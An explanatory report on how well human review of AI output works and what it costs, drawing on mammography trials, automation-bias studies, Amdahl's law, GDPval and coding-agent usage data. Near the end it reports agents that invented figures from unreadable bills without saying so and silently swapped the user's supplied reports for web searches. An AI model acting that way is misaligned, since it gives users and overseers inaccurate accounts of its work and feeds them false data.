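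Neither study tested the AI without a clinician, and it is hard to see how they could have, because the tool reads notes and cannot examine a patient. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool's checks helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. But she had to listen to the infant's heart herself, and she heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope.

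### Sending people the right cases

In most of these experiments, a person judges every case. As with long tasks, a designer can save time by sending people only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. This also gives people fewer chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Whether human review improves the result can depend on which cases the person reviews. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 50% of the errors they see but also changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones. If they review every case, they fix 25 errors and introduce 95, which leaves 880 right. Now suppose the AI also gives confidence scores, and 40 of its 50 errors are among the 100 cases with the lowest scores. If the same person reviews only those 100, they fix 20 errors and introduce 6, which leaves 964 right. The review now helps because the AI's accuracy on the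 cases the person sees is 60% instead of 95%, well below the break-even point above which they introduce more errors than they fix.

This works only if the score is informative. If the 100 cases contained just 5 errors, as a random sample would on average, the person would do more harm than good. The 10 errors the AI made confidently also go through without review.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested routing on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at after first reading the examination without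 the marks.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported how the cancers were distributed after the first 80,000 women.

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

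The score was therefore very informative. About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found.

The full trial had nearly 106,000 participants. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The AI group had 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms.

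The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, is a better measure of missed cancers than the number found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group's result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both.

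This is the strongest evidence here that a hybrid system can beat skilled people working without AI. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from routing, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. Routing saved work by reducing the number of readings, but fewer readings would not by themselves find more cancers, so the scores and marks probably account for most of the extra detection.

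MASAI also had no AI-only group, so it did not test whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed on a par with two radiologists.

A next step would be to let the AI clear the examinations with the lowest scores without a radiologist. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, it takes about 100 hours of reading to find one cancer among examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Dropping those readings would remove about two thirds of the remaining workload but could miss 6 of the 244 cancers. A health service might prefer to spend the time elsewhere, though that decision depends on values as well as accuracy.

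The score is much less useful for the cancers that radiologists miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for cancers found at screening to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers unchanged. Some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier image. But when one is visible and gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the image, and that radiologist already knows the score is low.

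### Why people miss the AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several medical experiments on it. In the clearest, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

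| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The last column treats the results as catch rates and wrong-override rates. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in the main test, so only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on them, by about one percentage point. The AI was simulated and the ratings had no consequences, so these figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a clinic.

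People can also rely too much on the absence of an AI alert. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British radiologists and other screen readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and had unusually many AI errors.

When errors are rare, it is hard to read every output as if it might be wrong. Someone who reviews 200 outputs a day sees about two errors a day if the system is 99% accurate, and about one a week if it is 99.9% accurate. Reviewers may start approving outputs without much thought, which is often called approval fatigue. The experiments here don't measure this directly, because they include far more errors than a good system would make. But even a reviewer who has almost stopped intervening, catching only 10% of errors and wrongly overriding 1% of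 correct outputs, would lower the accuracy of a 99% accurate system to about 98.1%.

Using AI for a long time may also weaken the skill that reviewers need. In a Polish study, 19 experienced endoscopists found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterward. The study covered only the three months before the change and the three months after it, so other changes could explain some of the drop.

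### What helps people catch mistakes

Designers suggest explanations more often than any other remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but this is weak evidence that they caught more of its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Sánchez argues that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

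The form of the advice may matter more than whether it includes an explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found large differences in accuracy between formats. Physicians were not clearly more accurate with a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses than without the LLM.

Training doesn't fully protect people from wrong AI suggestions either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

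A more direct remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the person has reached their own. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that cases with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The AI could not bias the first readings, but the radiologists still had to do all of them.

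An organisation can also measure the two rates instead of assuming them. It could add known errors to a reviewer's queue, count how many the reviewer catches, and have an expert panel recheck a sample of the reviewer's overrides. Sánchez similarly proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians disagree with the AI and test how well they work without it, but notes that nobody has yet validated these measures.

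A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing how often a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers evaluated it. The researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

### Trained teams and what accuracy leaves out

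Many of these results come from people using an unfamiliar system in an artificial task, and trained teams may do much better. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments may not represent how organisations use AI. In their 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Nearly all the MASAI radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and their results were good.

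The objection has some force, but MASAI does not show that experienced teams improve on a strong AI, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Training also has to keep up with improvements in the AI. If a team with a catch rate of 50% reduces its wrong-override rate from 10% to 3%, its break-even AI accuracy rises from 83% to 94%. An AI that is 98% accurate on the same task will still do better without the team's review.

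Accuracy scores leave out part of what people contribute, because someone has to supply the question and the answer key before an experiment starts. In Goh and colleagues' trial, clinicians had already examined the patients and decided which facts to include in the case descriptions. The researchers warn against taking GPT-4's score as a reason to let it diagnose patients without a physician.

An override can also be right even though the answer key counts it as wrong. A doctor may reject the treatment with the best survival rate because the patient cares more about staying at home. A researcher reviewing antidepressant trials may know that patients worry about a side effect that the eligibility criteria ignore. Such cases are mostly a reason to ask people about goals and context before the work starts and to consult them again when something unexpected comes up, and only a weak reason to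 have them re-judge thousands of abstracts against criteria they have already approved.

People can also take responsibility for a decision. Lång and colleagues point out that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, whatever its effect on accuracy. A health service may have good reasons to want a named person to answer for each result. It should still measure how many errors that person catches and how many they add, because having someone accountable doesn't help a patient whose cancer both the AI and the radiologist missed.

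## Human review as a limit on speed and cost

Human review takes time and costs money even when reviewers make no mistakes. Some writers therefore expect companies to remove people from AI systems, even where having people involved makes the results more accurate.

### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues against a proposal to make AI safer by limiting it to "tool" AI, which gives answers and advice while people approve and carry out every action.

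Gwern's first argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast, while a rival without that person can exceed that limit. Human steps can also start to lower quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people helped by choosing among its suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

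Gwern adds that people want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a way to arrive. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the move to agents, but he expects that the pressure to adopt them will persist.

Gwern also argues that agents will become more capable than tools. A system can learn and reason better if it chooses which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and when to look something up. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it can match any tool if it has learned when acting doesn't help.

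This second argument counts against requiring a person to approve every search or calculation, but much less against checkpoints between steps. A screening component can determine how much reasoning an abstract needs and which documents to consult, and still pass its decision to a person.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that the issue was specialisation rather than competition between tools and agents. He agreed that people would build useful agents and did not claim that humans must always stay in the loop. But he thought most of a system's intelligence would come from training a very large model to predict static data, because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He called such a model an "intelligence forklift". In his account, the one behind GPT-3.5 used 99.9% of the computation, and a light "adapter" turned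 it into a chatbot.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that intelligence has to come from acting. But it gives little reason to keep human steps, because a developer can put the same forklift inside an agent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that doing so was very easy and that competition would encourage it. Developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning since then, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date.

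### Amdahl's law

Gwern's trading example is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *h* of the original time stays human and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which 20 have to stay human, and AI does the other 80 hours of work 50 times faster. The job then takes 20 + 1.6 = 21.6 hours, so it is 4.6 times as fast. Even an AI that worked instantly could only make it 5 times as fast.

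AI also creates new work, because someone has to read and correct its output. If this takes 15 hours, the whole job takes 36.6 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.7.

| Speed of the AI | Hybrid, no new review | Hybrid, 15 hours of new review | AI does the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 36 hours | 51 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 times | 28 hours | 43 hours | 10 hours |
| 50 times | 21.6 hours | 36.6 hours | 2 hours |
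| 1,000 times | 20.1 hours | 35.1 hours | 6 minutes |

When the AI's speed rises from 50 to 1,000 times a human's, the hybrid with review finishes only 4% sooner, while the agent finishes in a twentieth of the time. Faster models therefore soon make little difference to the hybrid's completion time unless they also reduce the hours of human work.

### Letting the AI run ahead of the reviewer

Drexler responds to the speed argument by saying that people can guide and monitor AI from outside the loop. In the 100-hour example, a second person could do the 15 hours of reading while the rest of the job continues. The job might then take about 21.6 hours again.

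The reader may find a mistake after later steps have used the faulty work, but a fast AI can repeat its part quickly. If one job in four needed a complete rerun of that part, this would add only 0.4 hours per job on average, plus the time to redo any human work that relied on the mistake.

This works well for drafts or unreleased code, but badly for share trades or drug prescriptions, where a mistake may do harm before anyone finds it. It also doesn't reduce the cost, because the company still pays for 35 hours of human work. Drexler's reply therefore answers the objection about delay better than the one about cost.

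### Try the model, review, and redo if necessary

People often let a model attempt a whole task, then review the result and do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much time this would save. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, from 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, experts compared AI work with a human professional's work without being told which was which.

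On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and an expert needed 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. If *H*, *R* and *M* are these three times, and the model's work is good enough with probability *w*, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Patwardhan and colleagues counted the work as good enough only if the expert preferred it to the professional's. They also considered a person who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* on average. The last two rows of the table apply the same formulas to better models that are as fast as GPT-5.

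| Model | Good enough | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times as fast with one attempt and a review. GPT-4o made the work slower, because people spent more time reviewing bad attempts than they saved on good ones. With a single attempt, a model's output has to be good enough in about 28% of cases to save any time.

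Better models speed up the work, but review time limits the gain. In round numbers, a model that was always right would replace 400 minutes of work with 100 minutes of review and 5 minutes of model time, which is 3.8 times as fast (3.6 with the exact averages). For a tenfold speed-up with this model, the expert would have to finish the review in about 36 minutes.

Some of the assumptions bias the calculation against the model. Experts rated many of GPT-5's losing attempts as acceptable but worse than the professional's, so a busy person might use them anyway, or correct them instead of starting again. Reviewers would also get faster with practice, and the calculation leaves out the review that human work often needs too.

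Other assumptions favour the model, namely that the reviewer always knows whether the work is good enough and that serious mistakes cost nothing extra. The figures for repeated attempts are also calculated as if each attempt were equally likely to succeed. METR's repeated runs showed that models tend to keep failing the same tasks, so a person could spend hours reviewing new attempts at a task that the model can't do.

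### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that did not keep the amount of review fixed. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other developers normally review before merging it into the project. The study uses records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

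By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The changes had also become larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

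The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, and review changed a great deal as a result.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with human comments rose only about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers. If the company had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more of them than they did, total output could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. People's capacity for careful review limited the process, as Amdahl's law predicts, and the company got past the limit by commenting on a smaller share of pull requests.

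Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. This gives Drexler some support, because the company removed many people from the process without a sudden increase in visible failures. But these measures miss many defects, and more lenient review can keep the merge rate high. Delays remained where people were still involved. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of similar size to go from the first human review to merging.

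Other software projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it.

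AI doesn't always speed up the person using it either. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools from early 2025. He et al. suggest that the age of the code may partly explain why their own results differ. At their company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The tools have also improved a lot since METR's trial, so the trial is poor evidence of what they can do now.

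### More code than finished software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code, and compared their output before and after they adopted AI. They matched each developer with a similar one from a year earlier for comparison.

The researchers added up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for other people to use).

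Excluding agents that work alone, commits rose by about 140%, much more than the 30% increase in releases. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which is slightly unfair because only the 180% includes those agents.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing and testing. The benefit of extra code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, neither input can replace the other, so the scarcer one limits output. Their results fit an elasticity of about 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

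If human effort stays fixed, there is a limit to what even an unlimited supply of code can achieve. Suppose that 1% more code initially raises the next stage's output by *θ*%. With an elasticity of 0.25, the most that stage's output can grow is by a factor of

(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

For *θ* = 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26%. For *θ* = 0.9, where the stage depends mostly on code, output can slightly more than double. In practice developers would spend less time on coding and more on the later stages, so the real limit should be higher.

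Human bottlenecks may not be the whole explanation. AI often writes longer code than people do, which inflates line counts, and developers may have few extra ideas worth releasing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Removing human reviewers won't increase use if users don't want the extra software.

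The bottleneck can also move. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams and shift resources to the later stages. That would raise output while keeping people in the process. AI that could test and release software would also raise output, but with fewer people.

### When one bad step spoils the product

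The economist Michael Kremer made a similar point about quality in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything, so the steps' chances of success are multiplied together, as in the earlier calculation for long tasks.

Suppose AI does nine steps of a job and a person does the tenth correctly 90% of the time. If the AI gets each of its steps right 80% of the time, the job succeeds 12% of the time, and raising the person's accuracy to 99% adds about one percentage point. If the AI gets each of its steps right 99% of the time, the job succeeds 82% of the time, and the same improvement in the person's accuracy adds eight points.

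Better AI therefore makes a good human step more valuable, which supports the view that skilled reviewers will stay in demand, but it also makes a mediocre step more of a drawback. A company could gain the same eight points by training the reviewer or by replacing them with a system that is right 99% of the time.

### Several AI steps with one human check

When AI does several steps in a row, a person can check only the last output instead of every step's output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run of steps a chain. It argues that most estimates of automation miss this large saving because they treat each step separately and ask whether a person or an AI does it better.

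In the model, a person who gives one step to AI spends time on each attempt writing the request and checking the result, and repeats this until the AI succeeds. If an attempt takes *t* minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *t*/*q*. If the AI does a chain of steps, the expected time is the time needed to check the last step divided by the probability that every step succeeds. The model's example has three steps (the unit of minutes is added here).

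| Step | Time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% | 26.3 minutes |
| Second | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% | 11.7 minutes |
| Third | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% | 4.4 minutes |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and AI only the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the end result, each attempt takes 4 minutes and succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 25.7% of the time, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. Giving AI the second step saves time overall, even though AI usually gets it wrong, because a human step in the middle would prevent AI from running all three steps with a single check at the end.

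The result depends on how easy it is to check the end of a chain. The model assumes that checking the third step takes 4 minutes whether AI did one step or all three, and that the person notices every failure. If the final check took more than about 9 minutes, the chain would lose its advantage over assigning the steps separately. A person can't judge the conclusion of a systematic review as quickly as they can check one extracted number, so long chains may save much less there.

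The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The company gives none of them to AI if the good and bad steps alternate, but gives both good steps to AI if they are next to each other, which reduces the total time from 28 to about 24 minutes.

Small improvements in AI can therefore cause sudden changes. Suppose two neighbouring steps each take 8 minutes by hand, and a chain of AI steps needs a 6-minute check at the end. If the AI's success rate is 60% per step, the chain takes 16.7 minutes, so it is faster for a person to do both steps in 16. At 65% the chain takes 14.2 minutes, and both steps switch to AI together. A hybrid system could look stable for years and then lose several checkpoints when one new model is introduced.

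Demirer, Horton and colleagues find some support for the model in data on how people use AI. The steps that AI carries out tend to occur next to each other, and among similar steps, those with neighbours done by AI are more likely to be done by AI too. These are correlations, and for many occupations the researchers used a language model to work out the order of the tasks.

If a chain of AI steps grows to cover the whole job, it becomes an end-to-end agent, and a person reviews only the finished work, as in GDPval. The company then has to decide whether to keep paying for that review.

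### What it is worth to remove the person

The limits on hybrid systems are also reasons to build agents. In the 100-hour example, the hybrid with review takes 36.6 hours, while an agent that works as fast as the hybrid's AI components takes 2. A company that could trust the agent would therefore finish about 18 times faster. That could be decisive in a business like trading, where the fastest firm wins.

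Many organisations would gain less than this suggests. Removing people saves the same 35 hours of human work whether the AI is 50 or 1,000 times as fast as a person. A health service that needs a literature review by the end of the month gains little from getting it in 2 hours instead of 37. It would gain more if it wanted hundreds of reviews and had too few people to check them.

The GDPval figures allow a rough estimate of when review is worth its cost. An expert review cost $86 per task on average, and GPT-5's attempt cost less than $1. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or at most about 1.8% of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If the reviewer catches all of these, the review pays for itself when such a mistake costs more than about $4,700 on average. If the reviewer catches half, the threshold is about $9,400. This estimate ignores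 the value of catching ordinary bad work, which would lower both thresholds.

A newer model that made a tenth as many catastrophic mistakes would raise the threshold to about $47,000 for a perfect reviewer. A company might then stop reviewing routine sales slides but keep reviewing structural calculations, where one mistake could cost far more.

Companies can also automate the review. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pairs of GDPval outputs, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That doesn't show that the model would notice rare catastrophic mistakes, and catching those is the main reason to pay for review. But the model costs far less than an expert, so a company could use it to check every output and send people only the doubtful ones.

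## How organisations divide work between people and AI systems now

If human review is as slow and expensive as those calculations suggest, companies should be cutting it as AI improves. Surveys and usage records from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much of it they have cut. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, and it covers software development much better than other kinds of work.

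### Deployed systems in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or pilot use. The survey figures below come from those 86, many of whom skipped some questions.

In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the "agent" was a pipeline whose sequence of steps developers had set in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The AI decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it kept the agent in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

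People also intervened often. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their system took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than 5. A step could be one database query or a long piece of analysis, so these counts don't measure how much work the AI did between interventions.

The teams mostly gave reliability and control as their reasons. They found it hard to predict how an agent would plan a complex task, and few had an automatic way to tell whether the result was right. The insurance team, for example, learned of mistakes only when an approval was late or money was lost. Teams that used an LLM to judge outputs also kept human reviewers. Some sent experts the outputs with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest. This resembles the routing in the MASAI trial, but the random sample also gives people a chance to find mistakes in outputs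 with higher scores.

Speed mattered less to these companies than you would expect from Gwern's argument. About two thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for an answer, and interviewees said even agents this slow were ten times as fast as people.

Some teams also kept old models running because switching to a newer one would break the prompts and tests they had built around the old one. A working pipeline can therefore stay in use after a better model comes out, even if a new pipeline built around that model would perform better.

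Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could remain a deliberate design principle. Their data only weakly support this, because a survey of one period can't show a trend. The surveyed teams also said they relied on people partly because they had no good tests, though such tests may become available. The sample overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, and the strongest models in use were ones like o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which developers have since replaced several times.

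### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic studied how people used it and published the results in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share was over 40% among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

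These two trends are compatible because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, whereas users who let the agent run have to watch it and interrupt. In Drexler's terms, experienced users were moving from participation to monitoring.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as published in The Greek Courier, reports that the median turn, the stretch of work before Claude stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less over time, with the average falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session.

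Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". It cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that the model is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. But Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model's 80% horizon was well under an hour, so users may be right to check its work more often than every five hours.

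Use of these agents has grown. According to a later Anthropic report based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic also reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Agents working alone on paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do freelance work without human help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at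 least as good as the freelancer's.

| Agent | Share of projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at the launch in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Since launch, the spending limit per project had risen from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent had been added to criticise each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Some of the sixfold increase therefore comes from the second agent and the larger budget. The table leaves out stronger models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra, which had no score on the leaderboard.

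Nobody has run the index with a person helping the agent, so its results don't measure how well a hybrid system would do, but the reasons projects failed at launch give some indication. About 46% of failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had problems with their files, with some projects in more than one group. A person could spot a missing file or a video that cuts off early within minutes and send the work back, but couldn't do much about a childish drawing without redrawing it.

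The Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. The agents could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The time horizon is therefore a poor measure for this work, and task length is a poor guide to which projects need a person, as it was for METR's shorter tasks.

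These results also count against having a model do the reviewing. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until it matched the human scores for older models, but it greatly overrated the new ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and agents are still bad at using that kind of software. The judge put the models in roughly the right order, so it can track progress, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide which work to accept.

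Agents do better where a program can check the result. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, the best agent passed 45.9% of tasks and scored 77.4% on average. If a pass means full marks, its failed attempts averaged about 58%. Many of them may have been worth finishing by hand, although someone would first have to find the errors.

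Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the models it covers, including the two newer ones in its title, reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

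Higher scores would not necessarily mean agents could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index also excludes projects that involve talking to the client, and finding out what a client wants is one of the tasks Drexler expected people to keep.

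### Dividing one task between a person and an agent

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI agents the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three experienced freelancers for each task and tested four agent set-ups. They recorded what each person and agent did on the computer, then broke the recordings into steps to compare them.

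On tasks that both completed, agents took 88% less time than human freelancers. The freelancers charged about $25 per task on average, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents with known costs. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

Some of the failures would be hard to catch at a final checkpoint. One agent couldn't read figures from scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't extract numbers from the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports instead. A reviewer who looked only at the finished spreadsheet would have no reason to suspect the figures, and checking them against the bills would mean redoing most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

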